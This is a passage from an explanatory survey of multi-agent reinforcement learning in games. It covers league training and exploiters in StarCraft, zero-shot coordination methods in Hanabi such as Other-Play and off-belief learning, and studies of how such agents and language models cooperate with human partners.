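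After 57 days, the agent won all 24 games against two players from Master, the league below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. It played only Zerg on one map, with a few hand-written rules. Even so, Han and colleagues found that it used a wider range of strategies than AlphaStar's Zerg agent, which built almost only four types of unit in its public games against other Zerg players.

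A league can produce a versatile agent without covering the whole game. In *SCC*, Wang and colleagues (2021) used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation to train an agent that beat top professionals at a live event. *SCC* reports that the league trained on a single map with a single race, but that its agents also played well against other races and on maps they had never seen.

Huang and colleagues tried to make the exploiters' search less random by giving each a particular strategy. Some start from the current main agent and refine one of its most successful strategies, looking for weaknesses in how it fights. Others start from the imitation network and practise strategies that the main agent carries out poorly, looking for gaps in what it has learned. The researchers also trained their agents to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and rewarded them for scouting, which AlphaStar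 had rarely done, when it improved the prediction.

Huang and colleagues' agent won 35 games and lost 30 against four professionals, two of whom drew 10–10 with it. Training used 64 graphics cards per agent and 2,400 simultaneous games, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000. They call the agent superhuman, which overstates a 54 per cent win rate. But the professionals played up to 20 games each, so they had more chances to find a weakness than AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net.

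Researchers have also used exploiters and leagues outside StarCraft. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) applies league training to a team game, where exploiters can discover new styles of play. The Nash-DQN-Exploiter method in *Reinforcement Learning* needs only one exploiter, which repeatedly works out its best response to the main agent's current strategy. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) instead uses a league to teach a poker agent to recognise and exploit an opponent's mistakes. The agent trains against strong players, its own past versions and deliberately flawed players.

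## Why do agents that excel at Hanabi fail with unfamiliar partners?

AlphaStar's league prepared its agents for opponents who looked for their weaknesses. Hanabi has no opponents, but an agent can still fail because its partner doesn't understand it. By 2020, learning agents averaged about 24 of the 25 possible points when they played with copies of themselves. When researchers paired agents from separate training runs of the same method, the average could fall below 3.

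### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card they add, so a perfect game is worth 25. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players and four in larger games, and sees every hand except their own.

On each turn, a player does one of three things:

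- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand, for example "your first and third cards are red". This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard a card.** The team regains a token, but the card is out of the game.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card in its colour, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also regains a token.

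The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but some researchers instead count the cards the team had played by then. Bard and colleagues found that this choice matters a lot when partners misunderstand each other.

### Why a hint carries more than its literal meaning

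Two players can give at most 29 hints in a game, and larger teams even fewer. The team has 25 cards to play, and a player needs to know both the colour and the rank of a card to be certain of it. One hint can cover several cards, but there still aren't enough hints to identify every card, so players also have to work out why a partner gave a particular hint.

Suppose a player's partner tells them only that one of their cards is red. If the red 1 would be useful now, the player can infer that the card is probably the red 1, because otherwise the partner would have had little reason to mention it.

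Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Anna tells Carl that he has a 2. Carl will probably assume he can play it, but it is the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1. Ben, whose turn comes between theirs, can see Carl's card and expects him to make this mistake. The only sensible explanation for Anna's hint is that Ben holds the red 1, most likely as his newest card. Ben plays it, Carl can then play his red 2, and the team gets two cards played for one token.

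A newcomer could work out the finesse by thinking about what Anna wanted. Other conventions are arbitrary, so a partner has to know them already. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play your first card".

HatBot, a hand-written program for five players that Bard and colleagues describe, relies almost entirely on such a code. Each of its four partners can play or discard any of four cards, which makes eight possible moves besides hinting. HatBot numbers these moves from 0 to 7, picks the best one for each partner, adds up the four numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8. If the numbers are 3, 5, 0 and 6, the total is 14 and the remainder is 6. HatBot can give a colour or rank hint to any of the four partners, which makes eight kinds of hint, and the kind it chooses stands for the remainder.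 The partner whose number is 5 can see the other three hands, work out that their numbers add up to 9, and conclude that its own number is 5, because only 5 would give a remainder of 6. The other partners can work out their numbers in the same way, so one hint tells all four what to do, but only if they all know the code.

### The 2019 challenge and the rise in self-play scores

Bard and colleagues proposed two tests. One measures a team's average score in self-play. The other, the ad hoc test, places an agent with partners it has never met. The agent can first observe ten games these partners play among themselves, then plays a single game with them. The researchers recommended at least 1,000 such trials for each set of partners.

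Most of the early progress was in self-play. The table gives average scores for the best version of each agent:

| Agent | How it was made | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written rules | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat | Hand-written code similar to HatBot's | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent | Learning, early 2019 | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
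| Bayesian Action Decoder | Learning, early 2019 | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| Independent Q-learning | Learning, late 2019 | 23.97 | 23.69 | 22.76 | 21.29 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | Learning, late 2019 | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed a problem with learning Hanabi by trial and error. Agents explore by taking some actions at random, but a random hint carries no message. Suppose an agent deliberately gives a certain hint in only one situation in 100, and also picks one of its 20 actions at random one time in ten. A partner who sees that hint can be only about 65 per cent sure that the agent meant it.

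During training, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) shows teammates both the action an agent took and the action it would have taken if it had not been exploring. After training, the agent stops exploring, so the two actions are the same and teammates no longer need the extra information. With an additional training task, the best two-player agent averaged 24.08 points and played a perfect game 56 per cent of the time.

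The extra information accounts for only part of the improvement. Independent Q-learning, Hu and Foerster's baseline, did almost as well as SAD with two players and beat the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent by more than four points with five. Most of the progress during 2019 therefore seems to have come from better general methods, including a training set-up that ran 6,400 games at once on a single machine. SAD made more difference in larger teams, though with five players it still scored almost two points less than the hand-written code.

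Another way to raise scores is search, in which an agent works through the consequences of possible moves during the game. FireFlower, one of the hand-written bots that Bard and colleagues tested, considers each of its own moves and its partner's likely replies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best self-play agents that use search score above 23 points. But search depends on predicting what the partner will do, so it helps little if the prediction relies on a convention the partner doesn't know.

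### How private conventions form

Agents can develop a secret code without planning to. Early in training, an agent's "blue" hints might coincide slightly more often with a playable first card. Its partner is a copy of the same network, and training rewards that copy for playing its first card after hearing "blue". This makes the hint more useful, so the agent gives it more often. Another training run, with different early accidents, might settle on "red" instead, or use "blue" to mean "discard". Both codes can score equally well in self-play, so training for a high score doesn't favor the code that an outsider could guess.

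Bard and colleagues found this kind of difference between training runs. One agent used colour hints to indicate that its partner could probably discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. They took ten independently trained agents that scored at least 20 with copies of themselves and paired them with one another. Scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored almost no points with any other partner. They also tried pairing learning agents with SmartBot, but it crashed because its partner made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible.

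Their Rainbow agents were an exception, because separate runs learned nearly the same strategy. Rainbow can remember only the last action, and Bard and colleagues suspect this limits the strategies it can learn. It was also weaker in self-play than the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent. A better memory may let agents develop more efficient conventions, but it also gives separate runs more ways to differ.

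### Cross-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of comparison into a standard test called cross-play. Researchers train several agents separately with the same method, pair each with all the others, and average the scores. The aim is zero-shot coordination, in which agents cooperate well the first time they play together, without having seen each other play before.

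Twelve SAD agents, from three training runs of each of four network designs, averaged 23.97 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play. Not all self-play agents drop this far. Hu, Lerer and colleagues also tested published SAD agents that differed only in their random starting point. The one they selected for its good cross-play scored 23.99 with itself and averaged 20.99 with the others.

### Other-Play

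A game with ten levers illustrates the problem. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating, and they receive a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for any of nine indistinguishable levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Self-play will settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, since an agent that always meets its own copy can earn the full reward that way. But each training run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so agents from two separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. If both instead choose the odd lever, which pays 0.9, they always match. Mixing the two strategies doesn't help. If each player chooses the odd lever half the time and one of the nine at random otherwise, the average reward is only about 0.25. The odd lever's lower reward helps strangers coordinate, since they could expect just 0.1 if all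 ten levers paid 1.0.

Other-Play trains agents to find this kind of solution. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score J:

π* = arg max J(π¹, π²)

Other-Play instead maximises

π* = arg max E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's symmetries, meaning all the ways of renaming its parts that leave the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that has settled on the third lever now meets a partner that might have settled on any of the nine, so its training score falls to 0.11 and the odd lever becomes the better choice.

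In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of relabelling the five colours. In each training game, every agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so one agent's blue may be the other's red. A code that gives each colour a different meaning therefore no longer works. Ranks keep their labels because a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game.

Adding Other-Play to SAD raised cross-play from 2.52 to 15.32, with almost no loss in self-play. Without Other-Play, training SAD agents to also predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown raised cross-play to 17.65. Hu, Lerer and colleagues think this encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally reveal. With both additions, average cross-play was 22.07.

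Other-Play prevents only conventions that depend on treating equivalent things, such as the colours, differently. One of the agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That rule stays the same when the colours are rearranged, so Other-Play doesn't prevent it, even though an unfamiliar partner would be unlikely to guess it.

The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries. These are easy to list for Hanabi, which has five interchangeable colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding the symmetries of a new environment is computationally hard.

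### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed how an agent interprets what its partner has already done. The agent learns a policy π₁ that treats all past actions as if they came from another policy, π₀, while expecting everyone to follow π₁ from now on. Its estimate of the score still to come is

V(h) = E[ V^π₁(s) ], with s drawn from B_π₀(h)

Here h is everything the agent has observed. B_π₀(h) gives the probability of each possible game state, including the agent's own hidden cards, if everyone had followed π₀ so far. V^π₁(s) is the expected score from state s if everyone follows π₁ afterwards.

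At the first level, π₀ acts at random. A random partner's choice of hint doesn't depend on what it knows about the agent's cards. If it points out a green card, the agent learns that the card is green, but not that its partner wants it to play the card. Hu and colleagues call a policy that relies only on such facts "grounded". The agent still expects its partner to use facts sensibly in future, so it learns to give useful hints.

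A small game illustrates the difference between self-play and off-belief learning. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code and earn 10. With partners from other training runs, they earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 the rest of the time, because "on" may mean either animal. Agents trained by off-belief learning remove the barrier and earn 5 with any partner trained the same way.

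In two-player Hanabi, the grounded policy averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Agents can therefore score almost 21 points without any conventions, and the best conventions that self-play finds add only about three more.

The researchers recovered most of those three points by repeating the process. The second level interprets past actions as if the first level had taken them. Because first-level hints tend to point out useful cards, second-level agents can treat a hint as some evidence that a card is worth playing. By the fourth level, agents averaged 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. They had conventions again, but separate runs arrived at nearly the same ones because they all built on the same starting point. Hu and colleagues proved that, apart from training errors, each level has only one solution once the level below it and the amount of randomness in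 the policy are fixed.

That proof applies to games in which players take turns. In a game like the levers, both players choose at once, so there are no past actions to reinterpret and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Other-Play can solve that game. Unlike Other-Play, off-belief learning doesn't require the symmetries to be known, but it needs a simulator that can set up imagined hands and play out the next moves.

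### Reasoning by levels

K-level reasoning, an older idea from the study of human behaviour in games, also starts with a random player. Level 1 learns the best response to that player, level 2 the best response to level 1, and so on. Unlike off-belief learning, it assumes that the partner's future actions, as well as its past ones, come from the lower level. A level-1 agent therefore treats hints as wasted, because it expects its partner to keep acting at random. Level 1 averaged about 4 points in self-play, compared with almost 21 for the first level of off-belief learning.

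Hu, Lerer and colleagues had tried k-level reasoning for their Other-Play paper and got about 2 points in cross-play at the fifth level. Cui and colleagues got much higher scores, mainly by changing the training schedule. Level 5 averaged 17.17 in cross-play when they trained the levels one after another, and 22.14 when they trained all five at the same time. Training the levels together also took only 24 hours in total, instead of 24 hours per level.

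When the levels are trained in sequence, each one has a fixed partner and can learn its peculiarities. Level 5 averaged 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs, and it lost all its lives in about a fifth of those games. With simultaneous training, the corresponding scores were 23.47 and 23.16, because the partner keeps changing, which makes its signals less reliable, and the agent has to depend more on the literal content of hints. SAD had removed noise from partners' actions to help agents learn a code, but here some noise helps keep them from learning a private one.

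Cui and colleagues' final method trains one more agent as a partner for all the levels, with more weight on the top two. It scored 23.29 in cross-play and did not need a list of symmetries or a simulator that can set up imagined hands.

### Partners trained by other methods

Cross-play is a fairly easy test because both agents come from the same training method. Hu, Lerer and colleagues present zero-shot coordination as a problem for independent designers, such as several firms building self-driving cars, who must agree on a learning method without agreeing on particular strategies. But that agreement is itself a convention, and a partner built by a designer who never accepted it may behave very differently.

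Researchers therefore also tested agents with two learned partners that have known habits. Rank Bot usually hints at the rank of a card it wants its partner to play, and Color Bot usually hints at the colour. The scores are for two players:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
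| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |
| Cui and colleagues' final method | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 |

Other-Play's good result with Rank Bot is weak evidence of how it would do with strangers, because Rank Bot is itself an Other-Play agent. With Color Bot, Other-Play averages only 4.05. Its agents had learned to cooperate across training runs largely because they all came to favour rank hints. The level-4 off-belief agent does much better with Color Bot than with Rank Bot, while Cui and colleagues' agent does moderately well with both. Every method falls well short of its cross-play score with at least one of the two partners.

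Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, found that off-belief agents also did poorly with several kinds of self-play agents. Cui and colleagues had argued that this is an unfair thing to ask, since many strong self-play policies use codes that no outsider could follow. Nekoei and colleagues largely accept that no single policy can suit every expert partner at first sight. They conclude that agents should learn to adapt quickly, and they measure this with adaptation regret:

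R_T = T·C* − E[ C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T ]

C* is the best score possible with a given partner, and C_t is the agent's score at step t of adapting to that partner. If C* is 25 and an agent scores 5, 10 and 15 in three games, its regret is 3 × 25 − (5 + 10 + 15) = 45. Low regret requires both a good start and fast improvement.

None of the agents adapted quickly, which isn't very surprising, because nothing in their original training had rewarded them for adapting. They needed millions of interactions with a new partner, whereas Bard and colleagues' ad hoc test allowed ten games of observation. Plain independent Q-learning often adapted as fast as off-belief learning at first, although off-belief learning eventually scored higher. The Overcooked agent that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained with a variety of partners did adjust within a single game, but it only had to work out which job its partner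 did faster, which is much easier than decoding a partner's hints.

Earlier agents observed Hanabi as a long string of bits whose layout depended on the number of players. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) introduced R3D2, which instead reads a short text description of the game and compares it with a text description of each possible move. R3D2 learns through self-play, yet it could cooperate with agents from other algorithms that could not cooperate with one another. It can also switch between games for two to five players. According to Ramesh and colleagues, R3D2 averages at least 20 points in self-play with two to four players and about 18 with five, so it gives up some points for this flexibility.

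### Language models as Hanabi partners

Language models have not played millions of games of Hanabi with copies of themselves, so they have had less chance to develop private codes. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models from 2025 in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, and the others below 10.

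These scores are lower than those of the specialised agents, even though Ramesh and colleagues used a more generous scoring rule. They let a team that lost all its lives keep its points, whereas the off-belief agents got zero in such games.

The best scores also depended on a program that listed what each player could deduce from the hints so far. When models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn, o3 lost about 1.2 points on average and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7. Part of the difficulty was therefore keeping track of the state of the game, which the standard Hanabi software does for learning agents.

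Results also vary between test set-ups. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported about 6 points for two copies of DeepSeek R1, while Ramesh and colleagues got 14.2 from the same model with a simple prompt. They also trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on games in which another language model had rated the possible moves. Its average score rose by 7.5 points, to within about three points of o4-mini's.

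Ramesh and colleagues tested mixed teams with only one pair of models, Grok-3-mini and o4-mini. When the models kept their own notes, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, so their scores did not collapse as SAD's did in cross-play. Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

The two models may have cooperated because they had learned similar ideas about hints from human writing. Or they may have used few conventions, which would leave little for a new partner to misunderstand. Their low scores make the second explanation plausible, since the grounded off-belief policy averaged almost 21 in two-player games without conventions. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could check how often the models play cards that the hints have not fully identified, and whether a different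 model responds to the same hints in the same way.

Language models can also receive conventions in writing. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which tests cooperation with models of human players, included the game's rules and a published set of human conventions in the prompt. A self-play agent has no comparable way to learn a new partner's conventions before the first game.

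## How well do game-trained agents cooperate with people?

Cross-play scores, which measure how well agents from separate training runs play together, can greatly overstate how well those agents will play with people. A Hanabi agent that Hu and colleagues tested averaged 20.99 points in cross-play, but only 9.15 with human partners. Few researchers have tested agents with people, and the tests vary widely in strength. Some put people and agents on the same team, while others compare how well several agents play with human partners, or replace the people with models of human play.

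### Mixed teams in capture the flag and Dota 2

Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and ran five tournaments of eight people each. After two practice games against scripted bots, each person played seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents, some human and some agents. The participants did not know which players were agents, and they could not talk to one another.

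Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two FTW agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then their chance of winning was 5 per cent. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest from this that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, including people.

However, a strong agent that ignored its human partner might have done just as well. The researchers' formula assumes that teammates' ratings add up. If so, a 5 per cent chance of winning puts the mixed team about 510 Elo points behind a team of two agents, and the whole gap comes from replacing one agent with a person. Two people would be about 1,020 points behind and would win roughly three games in 1,000, which is consistent with their having won none. A mixed team that did better than this sum predicts would be evidence of cooperation.

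DeepMind also surveyed the participants, who rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. Since they didn't know who was an agent, prejudice for or against machines can't easily explain the ratings. But people may have liked having teammates that helped them win.

OpenAI Five's cooperative mode involved far more people but provides weaker evidence. After the match with OG in April 2019, OpenAI showed a game with people and AI-controlled heroes on the same teams. It then opened the mode to the public for a few days, and thousands of people took part. Sheever, a Dota presenter, said that an AI teammate had given its life for her hero and human teammates rarely showed such faith in her. OpenAI reported that its testers felt supported by the agents and learned from them.

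OpenAI had trained the network only with copies of itself as teammates, and the demonstration showed that it could still function when people controlled some of the heroes. This was probably easier in Dota 2 than it would have been in Hanabi, because each player can see where their teammates are and has no hints to decode. But the demonstration didn't measure how good a teammate OpenAI Five was, because there was no control group playing with other people or with scripted bots, and the players had volunteered to try the system.

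### Overcooked: human data or varied partners?

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran a proper comparison in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simplified version of the commercial game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

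The researchers argued that self-play prepares agents badly for this kind of cooperation. An agent that expects a perfect partner may wait for an onion that never arrives, or block a corridor that a copy of itself would have avoided.

"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" (2019) describes an experiment in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers recorded people playing together and trained a network to imitate them, a method called behavioural cloning. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this imitation as its partner. When paired with real people, the agent generally scored higher than agents trained by self-play or in a population. The imitation played rather poorly, but it gave the agent experience of the kinds of mistakes and habits it would meet in human partners.

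Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind suggested in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that the human data might be unnecessary. They used Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent to play with a varied pool of self-play agents and their earlier, less skilled versions. In tests with people in Overcooked, this agent scored higher than both a self-play agent and one trained with a model of human play. The participants also preferred it.

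Both results indicate that an agent needs to train with partners unlike itself, but they differ on whether those partners have to resemble people. Human data may be easier to do without in Overcooked, because many of the failures there involve speed, position and who does which job, and a pool of agents can cover many of those differences. Such a pool is less likely to include the particular meanings that human players have given to Hanabi hints.

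### Hanabi with human partners

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play, a method that trains agents to avoid arbitrary conventions, with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers used each shuffled deck twice, with a different person and a different agent each time.

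People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. This is good evidence that it cooperates better with people than this self-play agent does, though the sample is small.

The result is weaker evidence that the Other-Play agent was a good partner. People lost all three lives in 45 per cent of their games with it, compared with 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues counted the points from those games, but the published rules score them as zero. Under those rules, the Other-Play average could not have exceeded 13.75 even if every other game had been perfect. A hand-written agent from 2017 had already averaged about 15 points with people, although the conditions were different.

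In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues compared Other-Play with SmartBot, the strongest rule-based agent available. They expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular. Each of their 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. After every game, they rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" from 1 to 7, and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

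The scores of the two agents did not differ significantly, but results varied so much that the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. One person's three-game totals with the two agents differed by 57 points. Scores also rose from the first set of games to the second, which suggests that people were still learning.

Participants clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced were especially critical of Other-Play, while the ten novices rated the two agents similarly. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

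Part of the explanation is that Other-Play is designed for partners trained in the same way, while experienced people expect a partner to respond to hints as other experienced people do. When the agent ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". A human programmer wrote SmartBot's rules, so people may find its moves easier to explain. Siu and colleagues note that some people had similar complaints about OpenAI Five, whose style of play they could not immediately understand even when it worked.

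### A standard test with simulated people

Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* replaces the people with human proxies, which are networks trained to play like people. Its data come from hanab.live, a website where enthusiasts play Hanabi using the published H-Group conventions. These conventions include many techniques, which players combine differently depending on their skill.

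The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. They released only 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games, because they wanted to encourage methods that need little human data. The lowest score in the released games was 13 points, and the averages were 23.37 for two players and 23.25 for three. An agent can therefore learn from them how good players cooperate, but not how people recover from a complete breakdown.

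Building a proxy took two steps. The researchers first trained a network to imitate the full dataset. It was fragile, because one unusual move could put it in a situation that it had never seen in a human game. Copies of the imitation networks lost all their lives in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games. The researchers then improved each network through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation, much as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar:

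L = (1 − λ) L_RL + λ D_KL(imitation ‖ proxy)

Training minimises L, where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss and D_KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger λ keeps the proxy closer to human play. After this step, the proxies lost all their lives in fewer than 0.4 per cent of games.

The proxies still behaved much like the people in the data. In two-player games, they predicted the exact human move 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the imitation networks did. They gave hints about as often as people did and knew a similar amount about the cards they played. However, the researchers have not tested the proxies with real people.

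The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train against them. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. The results go on a public leaderboard. In an optional second test, the agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

The first results, in average points, were:

| Method | Human data | 2 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|
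| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| Training with an imitation of people | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation improved by self-play | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | Conventions in the prompt | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None added | 5.43 | 14.38 |
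| Imitation only | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Training with an imitation of people | Full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Human proxies with each other | Full dataset | 22.76 | 20.86 |

These results complicate the argument over Overcooked. Fictitious Co-Play trained with 144 different partners, but in two-player games it scored more than five points below the method of Carroll and colleagues, which used the released human games, so variety alone was a poor substitute for human data here. Yet off-belief learning, which builds conventions from the literal meaning of hints, scored higher than both without any human data. Human data clearly help when there are enough of them, since training with an imitation based on the full dataset almost matched the proxies.

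The language model DeepSeek-R1 chose each move based on a written description of the game. With two players, it lost all its lives in at least half of its games, even when the prompt explained the H-Group conventions. With three players, it scored highest among the methods limited to the released data, but by only 0.6 points. It played just 100 games, so this lead could easily be chance.

### Programs that follow written conventions

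The newest results come from Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026). In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, they had language models write programs that play Hanabi, instead of asking the models for every move. Each model had two hours to write, test and revise its program, without internet access. It could test the program only in games with copies of that program, but was told to write one that would work with independently written partners.

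They also made a hybrid. This is a neural network that learns through self-play, with an extra penalty when its move differs from the one the program would choose. The program supplies human conventions, while the network learns to keep track of long games. Chirra and colleagues tested both types with the challenge's human proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that Hanabi players wrote to follow the H-Group conventions:

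| Agent | With the human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, no conventions supplied | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, with written conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's program | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| The test partner with itself | 23.80 | 21.05 |

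The best hybrid scored about two points higher with the proxies than off-belief learning did in the same test. That result is not directly comparable with the 2025 table, where off-belief learning scored 21.04. The hybrids also scored higher with Will-Hanabi than Will-Hanabi did with itself.

An agent that does well with one model of human play may still struggle with another, and perhaps with many people. Off-belief learning did well with the proxies but very badly with Will-Hanabi, although both partners use conventions from the same community. Telling Claude Fable 5.1 about the conventions raised its program's score with Will-Hanabi by more than five points but made no clear difference with the proxies. This may be because the written guide and Will-Hanabi both used only the first level of the conventions, whereas the proxies had learned from players who mix techniques.

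Both partners also represent a particular kind of player. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes that competitive human players learn their conventions from a system that their community publishes and teaches. People who play Hanabi casually at home may not know that system. Chirra and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

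### Score, trust or preference?

Team score, the obvious measure of cooperation, can hide how much each partner contributed. A strong agent can raise the score while giving its human partner little to do, and a patient person can make up for a confusing agent. Tencent's researchers encountered the first problem in Honor of Kings, a game in which their AI had beaten professional teams.

In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023), Gao, Liu and colleagues first let people and agents send each other short commands about where to go and what to do there. The agent estimated the value of the commands it received and chose which one to follow, so it could reject a bad request. The researchers found that these agents could work with human teammates of different skill levels.

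In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues argued that an agent trained only to win may dominate the game and spoil it for its human teammates. Their method estimates how well a person would achieve their own goals with an ordinary agent, then rewards the new agent for improving on that. If a person would normally reach 60 per cent of a goal and reaches 75 per cent with the new agent's help, the agent is rewarded for the additional 15 percentage points. In tests with people, the new agents improved both the participants' results and their experience of the game.

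Researchers can also measure communication separately from score. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate how often the cards people play in Hanabi should fail if hints had only their literal meaning:

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − observed failure rate

If the hints and visible cards in Hanabi imply that 40 per cent of the cards a player plays will fail, but only 15 per cent do, the partner's choices must have carried some information beyond the literal content of the hints. This assumes that the deck was fairly shuffled and the player had no outside information.

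The gap was 26.2 points between human partners on hanab.live, and 16.4 points when people played with three older rule-based agents. Two of those agents chose hints by considering how the person would respond, and the third, called Outer, did not. Judging by the literal information, people took similar risks with all three, but the cards they played failed 34.4 per cent of the time with Outer and 14.4 per cent with one of the others. A positive gap can arise without an agreed convention, for example when a partner tends to hint at playable cards. A larger gap doesn't always mean better cooperation, either. But unlike the final score, the measure can help explain why one agent is easier to play with than another.

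Trust is harder to interpret because more isn't always better. Ideally, it should match how well the agent performs, so that people neither follow bad hints nor ignore good ones. Participants in the SmartBot study trusted Other-Play less even though the scores were similar, but this was not necessarily a mistake. They had seen it make moves they could not predict, and may reasonably have cared about more than the average score.

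Workload ratings can also be misleading. Some participants reported a low mental workload with Other-Play because they had become frustrated and stopped trying to work with it. Their questionnaire answers could be misread as a sign that the agent was easy to use.

Preference matters most when people can choose whether to keep using an agent, and score matters most when a mistake has serious consequences. A fair test measures both and compares the results with what the same people achieve with a human partner. Neither the Other-Play test nor the SmartBot study included human partners, but one of the studies in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) did. In that study, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learning agent. The researchers used their answers to develop standard questionnaires on how cooperative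 a partner seems.

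## What does a victory over human experts prove?

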